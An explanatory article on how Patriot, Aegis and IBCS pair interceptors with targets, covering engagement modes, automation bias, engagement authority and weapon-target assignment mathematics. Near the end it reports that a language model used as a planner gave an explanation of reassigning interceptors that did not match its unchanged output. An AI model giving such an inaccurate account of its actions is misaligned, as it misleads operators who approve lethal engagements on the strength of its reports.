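# Human approval of automated weapon-target pairing in air and missile defense

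## The steps from radar contact to missile launch

Air and missile defense means finding aircraft, drones and missiles that threaten a ship, a base or a city, and destroying them before they arrive. Defenders mostly use interceptors, which are guided missiles launched from a ship or from a trailer on land, against the faster threats. A radar picture can show a hundred objects or more, some of which may be airliners or the defenders' own aircraft. Since the 1980s, software has done much of the work between the first radar echo and the launch, including weapon-target pairing, the choice of which launcher and interceptor to use against which object. People mostly approve the result, or watch the software and step in when they think it is wrong.

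### Aegis, Patriot and IBCS

Aegis is the combat system on nearly all of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and Lockheed Martin is its main contractor. It dates from the 1970s, when the Navy wanted a defense against aircraft, anti-ship cruise missiles, and surface and underwater threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025). The first Aegis ship entered service in 1983. The radar searches for targets, tracks them and guides missiles at the same time. It can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Later versions of Aegis can also intercept ballistic missiles, which follow a fairly predictable arc to their target after their rockets burn out. The Navy had 49 ships with that ability in December 2023 and planned to have 56 by the end of fiscal 2025. In April 2024, two of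 its destroyers fired the SM-3, which intercepts missiles above the atmosphere, at Iranian missiles headed for Israel. This was the SM-3's first use in combat.

Patriot does a similar job on land. A battery has one radar, a control station in a truck-mounted shelter and up to eight launchers. Each launcher holds four of the older PAC-2 interceptors or 16 of the smaller PAC-3, according to the *Patriot Air Defense System* chapter of an Army manual. Raytheon makes Patriot, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army first fielded it in January 1984. Its first targets were aircraft. Upgrades from 1988 onward added short-range ballistic missiles, and it also engages cruise missiles and drones.

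Patriot interceptors are scarce in 2026. In July the Army gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to make them (Stone 2026, *US strikes $58.6 billion Patriot missile deal amid rising stockpile concerns*). Days later the Pentagon announced agreements meant to triple production (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*). Ukraine will still have to wait until the early 2030s for the $2.1 billion of missiles that Washington approved in November (Stone, Shalal and Balmforth 2026, *US approves $2.1 billion Patriot missile sale to Ukraine*). A poor choice of weapon can therefore waste an interceptor that takes years to replace.

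IBCS, the Integrated Battle Command System, is a network that Northrop Grumman builds for the Army. It has no radar or missiles of its own. A Patriot battery has traditionally fired on what its own radar could see. With IBCS it can fire on another unit's radar data, which extends the area it can defend and makes two units less likely to shoot at the same target (CSIS, *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS)*). The connected weapons can engage targets ranging from drones to ballistic missiles. The Army began testing IBCS in 2015, has now fielded it, and plans to replace seven older command systems with it. *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026) describes software that merges data from many sensors into one air picture and works out the most effective weapon for each threat.

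### One track, step by step

Suppose a Patriot radar picks up something low and fast, heading for an airfield.

The first step is detection, in which software turns raw radar echoes into contacts. A contact means only that something seems to be there. The software does this without human involvement, although people decided earlier where to point the radar.

As more echoes arrive, the software links them into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, course and any labels assigned to it. The crew and the computer then work from the track, usually without anyone seeing the object. Tracks can be false, and Aegis has a setting that removes those that look like weather clutter. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares several automatic Aegis functions, including this one, with their Patriot counterparts.

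The next step is classification, deciding what kind of object the track is. Software usually assigns a label such as "aircraft", "cruise missile" or "ballistic missile", based mainly on how the object moves and the details the radar can detect. People may add outside information. A related task is to tell real weapons from decoys.

Identification means judging whether an object is friendly, hostile or unknown. The evidence includes the object's location, speed, course and electronic emissions, and the result of an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio question that an aircraft answers to show that it is friendly. A missing answer proves little by itself, since a friendly aircraft's equipment may have failed. Commanders can also set aside corridors, altitudes and times for friendly flights, and an aircraft that keeps to them is more likely to be judged friendly. On both Aegis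 and Patriot, the crew can assign identities by hand or let the system assign them using preset criteria.

(Military usage is untidy here. The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defense, treats classification as a task inside identification. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a crew can be right that a track is a fighter jet and wrong about which air force owns it.)

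For the tracks that look dangerous, the software then estimates what each one is aimed at and where and when it will land, and ranks them by urgency. Human judgement enters mostly beforehand, when commanders list the places to be defended in order of priority. If the airfield in the example is high on that list, the track will probably rank high too.

Weapon-target pairing uses the ranking, the positions of the launchers and the capabilities of each interceptor to assign a launcher and missile to a track, along with a radar to support the shot if the missile needs one. Software normally computes the match by solving what amounts to a large optimization problem. The result may commit more than one missile. When time is short, a unit can fire two at a target almost together. With more time, it can fire one, check the result and fire again if necessary.

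Next, either a person or the software decides whether to give the order to fire, depending on the mode in which the crew is running the system. The inputs to this decision are the recommended engagement and the labels the track received in earlier steps. In Army and Navy usage, an engagement is an attack on one track.

Launch is almost entirely automatic. Patriot's control computer sends a command to the chosen launcher, the missile checks itself, and a fault in the sequence keeps the motor from igniting. The radar then picks up the missile in flight and opens a two-way data link, which the computer uses to steer the missile toward the target until its own seeker can help. The operator can still abort during the flight, but this safeguard is limited because someone has to notice the mistake and be sure enough of it to act while the missile is on its way. Afterwards the crew or the software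 assesses the result, and the track may go back into the queue for another shot.

### What happens when the operator does nothing

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends an engagement and fires only after a person approves. In automatic mode, it fires at tracks that meet preset conditions unless a person stops it. Aegis has the same two modes under other names. IBCS seems to allow both as well, since Williams describes sending targeting data for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision". That passage, however, is about prototype links between defense and counter-strikes.

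If the operator does nothing in the last few seconds before the deadline, the system launches a missile in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

Operators may do nothing because they are still checking the track, are busy with another one, missed the alert, or trust the machine. If they do nothing, semi-automatic mode holds fire, which lets the track through if it is an incoming missile, while automatic mode launches, which may kill the crew if it is a friendly jet. Which default is worse depends on what is likely to be in the sky. Hawley accepts that defenders need a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which more missiles arrive at once than people could handle one by one. He also reports that early Army studies, to which he contributed, found Patriot's automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its logic handled ambiguous cases poorly.

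An operator in automatic mode monitors the system and intervenes when needed, which engineers call supervisory control. People often call this being "on the loop", and call the semi-automatic arrangement, where nothing happens without a human decision, being "in the loop". Being in the loop gives the operator far more power in principle. In Hawley's experience, people supervise such systems poorly, because they must stay vigilant for long periods when almost nothing happens and then make a sound judgement at very short notice.

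Keeping a person in the loop introduces the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Kahn and her co-authors divide its effects into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Approving a bad recommendation in semi-automatic mode is an error of commission. Failing to stop a bad shot in automatic mode is harder to classify because there is no instruction to follow, but it seems closer to an error of omission. The missile launches in both cases. The log may record a human decision only in the first, although the operator gave both about the same amount of thought.

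The person at the console may also lack the right to decide. Engagement authority, the right to order an engagement, is held at a named level of command. In American practice it starts with the joint force commander, who can delegate it. As a result, an Army officer commands the Patriot battery, while the area air defense commander, often the head of the air component, controls what it shoots at. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force kept engagement authority for all Patriot shots. By contrast, the U.S. Army delegates the authority to the lowest practical level for short-range weapons that defend against rockets and small drones, because such targets would arrive before a request up the chain of command could be answered.

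### Three questions inside one approval

An operator who approves an engagement is accepting three separate judgments: that the track is hostile, that it should be attacked, and that the chosen weapon is the right one for it.

Whether a track is hostile, whether to engage it, and which weapon to use are separate questions. A missile may be undoubtedly hostile but falling toward empty ground, in which case the best decision may be to save the interceptor. A drone may be worth attacking, but with a gun or a jammer rather than a missile that costs millions of dollars. The software can also find the right launcher and the best available interceptor for a track that is really an airliner. This combination is dangerous because good pairing makes the mistaken identification more lethal, and a crew that has only seen sensible pairings may take them as a reason to trust the identification too.

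Army doctrine defines identification authority, the right to say what an unknown contact is, separately from engagement authority. It also assigns identification, the decision to engage and control of the weapons to different functions within the team that runs an air battle. But it lets one person handle both identification and the engagement decision when the pace is light to moderate. So the three tasks may fall to three people who can challenge one another, or to fewer.

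Software can also take over the questions one at a time. On Patriot, the identification mode and the engagement mode are separate settings, and a crew can combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. The operator then has to approve every shot, but the software has already marked the track as hostile. Unless the operator rechecks that identification, they decide only whether to attack and rely on the software's judgement of whether the aircraft is friendly or hostile.

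A person also contributes differently to each of the three decisions. A person can often add little to the choice of weapon, which depends on geometry, timing and stock, because a computer handles these faster. The decision to attack depends on the rules of engagement and on how much risk a commander will accept. When identifying the track, a person may have information that never reached the computer, such as a radio call or news that a friendly flight is running late. A human check of the identification is therefore probably the most useful of the three, if there is time to make it.

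The U.S. Army identifies ballistic missiles by the shape of their trajectory and generally treats such tracks as hostile, because friendly aircraft do not fly that way. Once a track is classified as a ballistic missile, there is almost no need to decide separately whether it is friendly. This saves time when there is very little of it, and it is reasonable as long as the classification is right. If the software wrongly labels a track as a ballistic missile, the system also treats the track as hostile and, in automatic mode, launches at it unless somebody intervenes.

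## How software pairs interceptors with targets

The pairing algorithms in Patriot, Aegis and IBCS are not public, but mathematicians have openly studied the underlying problem since the 1950s, usually under the name weapon-target assignment. An outsider can therefore say what a good pairing is and how hard it is to find, but not which shortcuts a given system uses. Some of the theory has also been hard to obtain. *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (Hosein and Athans, 1990) mentions reports by the company Alphatech on pairing for the missile shield the US was then planning. The reports were unclassified but restricted, and Hosein could not read them.

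### The assignment formula

Number the incoming threats j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the weapons i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A weapon here means one type of interceptor at one location. The software has to choose xᵢⱼ, the number of shots from weapon i at threat j. In the standard version, it looks for the choice that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

while no weapon fires more shots than it has in stock:

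Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Sᵢ for every weapon i, with each xᵢⱼ a whole number.

Vⱼ is the value of threat j, roughly the damage it would do if it got through. pᵢⱼ is the chance that one shot from weapon i destroys threat j, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that the shot misses. The product of these miss chances (Π) is the chance that the threat survives everything fired at it. Multiplying that by the threat's value and summing over all threats (Σ) gives the expected damage. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) gives both this version and one that maximizes the value destroyed. The two have the same solution because the total value of the threats is constant.

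The kill chance p depends on the interceptor, the geometry and the time left, and it is zero for a threat the weapon cannot reach. The formula also assumes that shots fail independently, so two interceptors with a kill chance of 0.7 each would both miss only 9% of the time. But if both are steering by the same faulty track, they will tend to miss together, and the second shot will add much less to the chance of a kill than the formula predicts.

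V depends more on judgment. Das (2019), in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, shows one way to estimate it in a simulated air defense. The software rates each track as a low, medium or high threat based on its range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, type and apparent intent. Das wrote a small set of the 1,215 possible rules from intuition and expert opinion, let the software interpolate the rest, and tuned the result in simulation. A user also sets a "conflict level" beforehand, between 0 for peacetime and 1 for full-scale war. This changes how the software weighs intent, so it can move many tracks up or down the list.

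### Two shooters and two threats

Suppose threat T1 has a value of 10 and threat T2 a value of 6. Shooter A has a kill chance of 0.9 against T1 and 0.8 against T2. Shooter B has a kill chance of 0.7 against T1 and 0.2 against T2. Each shooter has one interceptor.

Firing the best shooter at the worst threat, the natural first move, can leave another threat poorly covered. A shot from A at T1 removes 9 points of expected damage, more than any other single shot, but it leaves T2 to B, which will probably miss.

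| Plan | Expected damage from T1 | Expected damage from T2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at T1, B at T2 (greedy) | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 5.8 |
| B at T1, A at T2 (best) | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Both at T1 | 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Both at T2 | 10.0 | 6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 10.96 |

The best plan accepts a somewhat lower chance of stopping T1 because A is almost equally effective against both threats, while B is useful only against T1.

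Suppose T1 is a friendly aircraft that the system has wrongly marked as hostile, as Patriot did in 2003. V is still 10 and the kill chances are the same, so the plan that fires B at T1 still has the lowest total and counts as optimal. That plan has a 70% chance of shooting down the friendly aircraft. With the right label, T1 would have dropped out of the sum and both interceptors would have gone to T2. The formula takes each target's identity as given, so a better solver would not correct the error.

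The standard formula has no term for the chance that a target is friendly, but a designer could add one. Suppose T1 has a 90% chance of being hostile and would do 10 points of damage if it is, while the loss of a friendly aircraft counts as 100 points. A shot with kill chance p then prevents 9p points of damage on average and causes 10p, so the software should hold fire. To add this term, someone would have to assign a number to the doubt and another to the aircraft and its crew, which may be partly why identification remains a separate step.

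### Greedy and exact methods

Merrill Flood suggested the model at a Princeton conference on linear programming in March 1957, according to *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*, a letter in *Operations Research*. The model was hard to solve because it is highly nonlinear, since a second shot at the same threat adds less than the first. Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, found that a linear program, which is much easier to solve, usually comes close. *On Optimum Target Assignments*, a 1959 note, gave a convenient algorithm for a special case.

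Later Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete, a result that Hosein and Athans call major. Nobody has a method that is guaranteed to solve every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and such a method for one of these problems would yield fast methods for all of them. Checking every plan soon becomes impractical as the numbers grow. With ten interceptors and ten threats, each interceptor can go to any of the ten threats or stay on its launcher, which makes 11¹⁰ plans, or about 26 billion. With twenty of each, there are more than 10²⁶. By October 1987, a Bell Labs paper, *Algorithm Suite for Defensive Weapons Allocation*, cited NP-completeness as its reason for using heuristics, which are methods that usually find a good plan but don't guarantee the best one.

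People tend to overstate the result. Hosein and Athans, for example, write that the running time of any optimal algorithm will grow exponentially with the size of the problem. That claim depends on a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, and it concerns the worst cases. Many ordinary cases are much easier.

A greedy method is optimal when the interceptors are interchangeable, meaning that each has the same chance against a given threat. It sends the next interceptor to whichever threat gives the largest drop in expected damage, recalculates, and repeats until the stock runs out. Hosein and Athans call this "maximum marginal return" and prove that it works for any problem where each extra shot adds less than the one before. A lone Patriot battery with one type of interceptor is probably fairly close to this case. The greedy plan failed for A and B only because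 they were not interchangeable.

The other easy case allows exactly one shot per threat. Diminishing returns then disappear, and the problem becomes linear, as Norkin notes. When there are equal numbers of interceptors and threats, the Hungarian method, which dates from 1955, solves it exactly and quickly.

The problem remains hard when a mixed set of launchers may fire several shots at the same threat, but exact methods have become good even there. Norkin takes logarithms, which turn the products of miss probabilities into sums and leave one smooth curve for each threat. Short straight lines above and below each curve then approximate it as closely as the user wants, and a standard solver can solve the resulting problem. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) report solving large problems in seconds with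 a technique that splits the problem into cases and discards those that cannot beat the best plan found so far.

Even a solver that takes only seconds may be too slow or too unpredictable. Its answer has to arrive before the chance to launch has passed, and its inputs go out of date as the threats move. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) puts the usual rate at one new assignment every one to two seconds. A perfect assignment based on ten-second-old radar data may be worse than a decent one based on current data. A greedy method is fast and takes about the same time on every raid, whereas an exact solver can be quick on one raid and slow on the next. A sensible design would probably start with a greedy plan and improve it until time runs out.

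When the software updates its plan frequently, small changes in the data can make it switch back and forth between two plans that score almost the same. The recommendation may then change while an operator is still reading it.

*A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) says that most semi-automated systems handled one target at a time, using some kind of greedy rule. The paper proposes a rival method and doesn't name the systems it describes, so it is weak evidence about air defense in 2009 and almost none about Patriot or Aegis today.

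### Firing in stages and giving up assets

The formula above is static, meaning it assumes that all the interceptors are fired at once, before any results are known. The dynamic version allows for firing one, checking the result and firing again, which saves interceptors when there is time. If each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying the threat, firing two at once succeeds 91% of the time. Firing the second only after a miss also succeeds 91% of the time, but uses 1.3 interceptors on average.

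Planning for more than one wave of fire takes much more computation, because the value of the first wave depends on the best response to every way it could turn out. In *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Hosein and Athans give a tiny example in which two missiles are heading for each of two assets. The defender has eight interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of a kill, and two chances to fire. The best plan is to fire four, one at each missile, and keep four back. Even in this case, finding the best plan took a search over every possible size of the first wave, because the score rose and fell several times as the size changed.

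The same work moves the value V from each missile to each asset, such as an airfield or an aircraft carrier. This matters when one hit is enough to destroy an asset, because stopping nine of ten missiles then achieves little. In one example, ten missiles are heading for each of ten equally valuable assets. The defender has 200 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of stopping a missile, and a missile that gets through has an 80% chance of destroying its asset. The algorithm of Hosein and Athans leaves three assets undefended and assigns two interceptors per missile at one asset and three per missile at the other six. On average, 5.30 assets survive. No plan could average more than 5.36, and spreading the interceptors evenly would save about 4.7.

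Military planners call this preferential defense. It requires knowing where each missile will land, and a defender who doesn't know must assign values to the missiles instead. Under preferential defense, software can have a good reason not to recommend a shot at a missile that is certainly hostile. A person who only approves or rejects recommended shots might never notice that the plan leaves an airfield undefended.

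The kill chances may also be inaccurate. When Hosein and Athans varied them, the number of surviving assets was very sensitive to kill chances above 0.5. Range tests and simulations can provide estimates, but an enemy can change the true figure by altering a missile's flight path or adding decoys.

### Choosing a shooter across a network

Suppose A and B belong to separate units that cannot talk to each other. Each unit picks the threat where its interceptor would most reduce the expected damage, and both pick T1. Nothing is fired at T2, and the expected damage is 6.3, which is higher than even the greedy plan's.

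A network such as IBCS makes this kind of duplication less likely. In the formula, p is normally zero for a threat that the launcher's own radar cannot see, but with the network it rises if another unit's radar supplies accurate enough data. In *Future Integrated Fire Control*, Young (2005) also expects earlier launches and describes several ways for units to share an engagement. The remote radar may be needed only for the launch, with the local radar taking over later, or it may support the whole flight. One unit can also launch an interceptor and hand control of it to another.

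In a network where any radar can guide any launcher, the software has to choose a radar as well as a launcher, so there are more possible plans. The launchers also differ more in position and type than those of a single battery, so the problem is further from the easy case where a greedy method is optimal. A good algorithm is therefore more valuable in a network, but the best plan is also harder to find.

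Designers also have to decide where the calculation runs. A central computer can consider every launcher at once, but messages to and from it take time, and the enemy can destroy it. Young prefers to run identical software on every unit and feed it the same air picture. Each unit then reaches the same recommendation and can tell whether it is the chosen shooter without asking. This works only if the pictures match. If one unit has a single track where another has two, identical software can produce different plans, and two units may fire at one aircraft or neither may fire. Young wrote the paper at Northrop Grumman, which now builds IBCS, but it came out ten years before the Army began testing that system and cannot show how its software works.

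*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a third arrangement, which uses bids. Each unit knows only its own weapons and may see only some of the threats. It calculates how much one of its shots would lower the total and sends that figure to its neighbors as a bid. The units pass the bids along, settle conflicts over the same threat, accept compatible bids together and repeat the process. One aim is to limit radio traffic, because transmissions give away a unit's position. The method did better than two older ones in simulation and is intended for drone swarms as well as missile batteries. Bidding still has the weakness of greedy choice. In the example above, a plain auction with no later swaps would give T1 to A, leave T2 to B and stop at 5.8.

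A network can improve identification because several radars together see more than a single radar does, but it can also spread a mistake. If every unit works from the same track, a friendly aircraft mislabeled as hostile becomes a target for all of them, and the software will pick the launcher most likely to hit it.

### What an interceptor is worth

The standard formula limits the number of interceptors but adds no penalty for using them, so the software will recommend firing one for almost any reduction in expected damage. In the example, once T1 has been removed as friendly, firing B's interceptor at T2 after A's lowers the expected damage only from 1.2 to 0.96, but the software still recommends it.

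Norkin adds a cost for each shot, as do Mammadov and colleagues. Suppose each interceptor in the original example, where both threats are hostile, costs c, in the same units as the damage. If c is below 2.8, the best plan is still to fire B at T1 and A at T2. If c is between 2.8 and 9, the best plan is to fire only A, at T1, and let T2 through. If c is above 9, the best plan is to fire nothing. Raising c past 2.8 therefore cancels B's shot and also moves A from T2 to T1.

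The purchase price is a poor guide to c. Small Wars Journal puts the price of the newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, at $3.9 million and its delivery time at about three and a half years. During a shortage, c should reflect what the interceptor could have stopped next week or next year if it had not been fired.

That cost has probably risen a great deal in 2026. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimate that the US had 2,330 Patriot interceptors before its war with Iran began in February. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* reports that their estimate had fallen to between 759 and 827 by late July. Army leaders avoid confirming such figures. The analysts worked from public information on use, production and stocks, according to Army Times (2026), so the true number could lie outside that range, but stocks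 have almost certainly fallen. In August, a US defense official and a NATO official called the shortage of advanced interceptors in Europe "beyond critical", according to PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026).

Mark Cancian and Chris Park, two of the CSIS analysts, wrote that smaller stocks may force the US and its partners to "take more risks with interceptions" (quoted in Stars and Stripes, 2026). They see no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD, a longer-range Army system, against ballistic missiles. In the formula, taking more risks means setting a higher c. Against a threat worth 10, a first shot with a kill chance of 0.7 saves 7 points and a second saves another 2.1. If c is 3, the defender should fire once and accept a 30% chance of a hit.

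Norkin allows a minimum kill chance for threats that the defender must be nearly certain of stopping, such as a missile that may carry a nuclear warhead. If each shot has a kill chance of 0.7, reaching 99% takes four interceptors when they must all be launched at the same time.

An operator cannot work out c, because it depends on future raids and factory output. If anyone sets it, it will be a commander or planner, in advance, perhaps through a rule on how many missiles to fire at each kind of threat. There is no public information on whether the software in service contains an explicit cost, either. Aviation Week also reports that the Army is running a competition for a low-cost interceptor. Cheaper missiles would ease the shortage but would also give the software more types to choose from.

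### Language models as planners

Autenrieb and Ostermann, two engineers at the German Aerospace Center, used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to pair interceptors with targets. They simulated ten interceptors, ten incoming targets and three defended assets on a flat map. At each update, the model received a text prompt listing distances, closing speeds, the time until each target would arrive, threat levels, asset priorities and the previous assignment. It had to return a list of ten target numbers. Ordinary code checked the list and queried the model again if the format was wrong. After repeated failures, a conventional solver took over. Each query took one to two seconds.

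The interceptors stopped all ten targets, but conventional methods did about as well. The test shows that the approach can work on an easy problem, but gives no evidence of an advantage over those methods. The problem was easy because the targets did not maneuver and there was an interceptor for each of them. A conventional solver or a random draw supplied the first assignment, and the model was instructed to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. When the first assignment was good, a model that only copied its input would have done well.

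Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4o mini and might handle harder cases. Unlike an exact solver, though, they would not provide a bound on how far their plan can be from the best one. The other 2025 and 2026 methods are also supported only by mathematics and simulated or numerical tests, with no real radar or interceptor involved.

A language model is attractive because it can weigh priorities without hand-tuned weights and explain its choice in words, but an example reply in the paper makes the value of the explanation look doubtful. According to the explanation, the model has reassigned interceptors 4 and 8 to deal with the most urgent threat, yet the list of targets above it is identical to the previous assignment. An operator who trusted the explanation would have approved a change that was not in the plan.

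## What the operator sees and approves in Patriot, Aegis and IBCS

An operator who approves an engagement in semi-automatic mode probably concentrates on the track and the decision to fire, and accepts the system's choice of launcher and interceptor by default. This description fits Patriot fairly well and Aegis less well. It is plausible for IBCS, but there is little public evidence for or against it.

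### The two consoles in a Patriot battery

A Patriot crew works at two consoles in the battery's shelter, the engagement control station. The tactical control officer, often a lieutenant, sits at one, and the tactical control assistant, an enlisted soldier, sits at the other. Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004) says the officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, while the assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. The study was a student case study at MIT that took the division of labor from a newspaper interview and the console layout from an Army field manual, so it is a better guide to how the job is meant to work than to what crews do under attack.

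The main display is a round map that shows friendly tracks in green, unknown tracks in amber and hostile tracks in red. It can also show the defended areas, terrain that blocks the radar, the predicted point of intercept, and the point where an interceptor would meet the target if it launched now. Bertuccelli calls this "operational" clutter. A small monochrome display below the map shows missile status. The engage button and an override are directly in front of the operator.

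The software ranks the tracks it recommends attacking in a list that Patriot crews call the to-be-engaged queue. For an aircraft, the crew can send an IFF query, look up where the track has flown, and ask outside sources such as an AWACS radar plane. For a ballistic missile, the officer verifies the launch and looks at an ellipse on the map that marks where the missile will probably land. Once the officer decides to engage, the assistant gives the engage command.

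Two people therefore take part in each shot, but they are not independent checks, because both work from the same tracks and the assistant has usually just helped the officer reach the decision. A red symbol means that the track is labeled hostile, but Bertuccelli describes nothing on the display that shows how certain the label is. He also found that the console simulators did not train crews for "ghosting", in which the radar displays targets that do not exist.

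In the sequence Bertuccelli describes, a launcher is selected and data is transferred to the missile after the officer verifies the track. Bertuccelli names the people who verify the track, but nobody who selects the launcher. The console has a section for launcher control, so the crew has some means of intervening, but his account suggests that the software's choice stands unless someone objects.

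Accepting that choice probably does little harm in most cases. A battery has few launchers, and people have already made the larger decision of where to put them. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-85 Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) has staff officers set priorities and war-game possible attacks before they choose a defense design. By the time a track appears, only one or two launchers may be well placed to engage it. The exception is a battery with both older and newer interceptors, where a crew that never questions the pairing may use a scarce missile on a target that a more plentiful one could have stopped.

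### What the officer weighs before firing

Bertuccelli was puzzled that crews still put Patriot in automatic mode when they knew about the false targets. He tried to explain this choice with signal detection theory, which treats a decision on uncertain evidence as a choice of threshold, here how sure the officer must be before firing.

A simple version of the sum shows why the threshold can be very low. Suppose the track is either an enemy missile, with probability q, or a friendly aircraft. Holding fire costs M lives if it is a missile, and firing costs F lives if it is an aircraft. If interceptors always hit, firing costs fewer lives on average whenever

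q > F / (M + F).

Bertuccelli puts M in the thousands and F below 10. With M = 1,000 and F = 10, the threshold is about 1%. By this arithmetic, an officer who thought the track was 98% likely to be a friendly aircraft should still fire.

That conclusion depends heavily on where the missile would land. If it is heading for a hangar with five people inside, M is 5 and the threshold rises to 67%. The impact ellipse may therefore matter as much to the decision as the color of the track. The calculation also needs a realistic starting value for q, which may be far below 1% for an ambiguous track when there are many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles.

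Bertuccelli came to doubt that the theory described Patriot crews. They did not seem to change their threshold or lose trust in the system after learning about the false targets. He suggested that a fuller model would have to include time and pressure, and that crews might misunderstand how the system behaves. He ran no experiment, so these were conjectures.

### Orders from outside the shelter

The officer at the console may be carrying out someone else's decision. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-15-1*, an older manual, states that "Patriot fights as a battalion" and gives a battalion's normal size as six firing batteries. The battalion has its own control station, where a tactical director watches the batteries' combined air picture. The Army calls the part of a command post that controls engagements a fire direction center. According to the Army's *FM 44-100-2*, this center turns target intelligence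 and fire control orders into directions for the units below.

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01.11* (2007) has a section on the air defense artillery fire control officer, an Army officer who works alongside the Air Force controllers and relays engagement orders and questions between them and the Patriot units. When the Air Force keeps engagement authority, as Hawley reported in 2017, an Air Force commander's approval of a shot can pass through this officer and the battalion to the lieutenant in the shelter.

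How much the lieutenant decides depends on the method of control. Under centralized control, a higher headquarters assigns targets or approves each engagement, so the lieutenant who presses the engage button may be carrying out an order. Under decentralized control, the battery may engage on its own within the rules, and headquarters intervenes to stop a mistake or to keep two batteries from firing at the same target.

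Centralized control also splits the pairing into two steps. The battalion picks the battery, and the battery's software then picks the launcher. A person may well have thought hard about the choice of battery, so "accepted by default" accurately describes only the choice of launcher.

A status panel in the shelter shows the current defense condition, attack warnings and weapon control status. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at tracks it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defense or on a direct order. The crew may therefore fire at an amber track under "weapons free", but under the other two only if the track attacks or an order comes. The officer has to keep the current status in mind because the track looks the same on the map under all three.

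### The Aegis combat information center

On an Aegis ship, the work done at Patriot's two consoles is divided among several stations in the combat information center, a darkened room with rows of consoles and several large screens. In *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, M. Bridget Young (1992) lists stations including a tactical action officer, a combat system coordinator, a missile system supervisor, a radar system controller and a tactical information coordinator. Her thesis is about attacks on enemy ships, so it is better evidence of who works in the room than of how they approve a shot at an aircraft.

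Broadly, the radar controller manages the radar, and the information coordinator manages tracks received from other ships and aircraft. The air warfare coordinator runs the air battle, and the missile system supervisor handles the engagements. The tactical action officer directs the whole fight on the captain's behalf.

On an Aegis ship, the captain is responsible for the weapons and can order an engagement personally or authorize the tactical action officer beforehand to do so. When several ships sail together, an air defense commander aboard one of them may also direct the others. An approval is therefore often a spoken exchange between several people over internal voice circuits, which gives more people a chance to object than in a Patriot shelter. However, one person's error can also reach the captain as a confident report, without the doubts that went with it.

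Young expected the automation to add to the crew's work. She wrote that combat systems would become more complex "through the use of computers, automation and increased operator workloads". She did not measure workload, but the worry is reasonable because software that tracks more objects gives operators more tracks to understand.

The Navy treats pairing as a task that an operator may do by hand. Its specification for ships' combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires each manual to explain how threat-to-weapon pairing works in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. The manual must cover the displays and "computer recommendations available to operators", along with their limitations, as well as reaction times, the zones in which a weapon cannot fire, and pairing after equipment has failed. For electronic countermeasures such as jamming, it must describe manual mode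 first, as the typical case, and then explain what changes in the other modes or with a smaller crew.

Presumably, an operator chooses the weapon in manual pairing, while in semi-automatic pairing the computer proposes one and the operator accepts or changes it. The specification covers Navy combat systems in general, and the finished Aegis manuals are not public, so the exact buttons and screens are unknown.

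Default acceptance also describes Aegis less well than Patriot because an Aegis ship carries a wider range of weapons. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, lists three types of Standard Missile, the Evolved Sea Sparrow missile, a 5-inch gun, the Phalanx close-in gun and electronic warfare equipment. A tactical action officer is likely to have a view on whether to use a missile or wait for the gun. With only seconds to decide against a fast missile, the officer may still accept whatever the computer offers. Nobody has published figures on how often crews overrule it.

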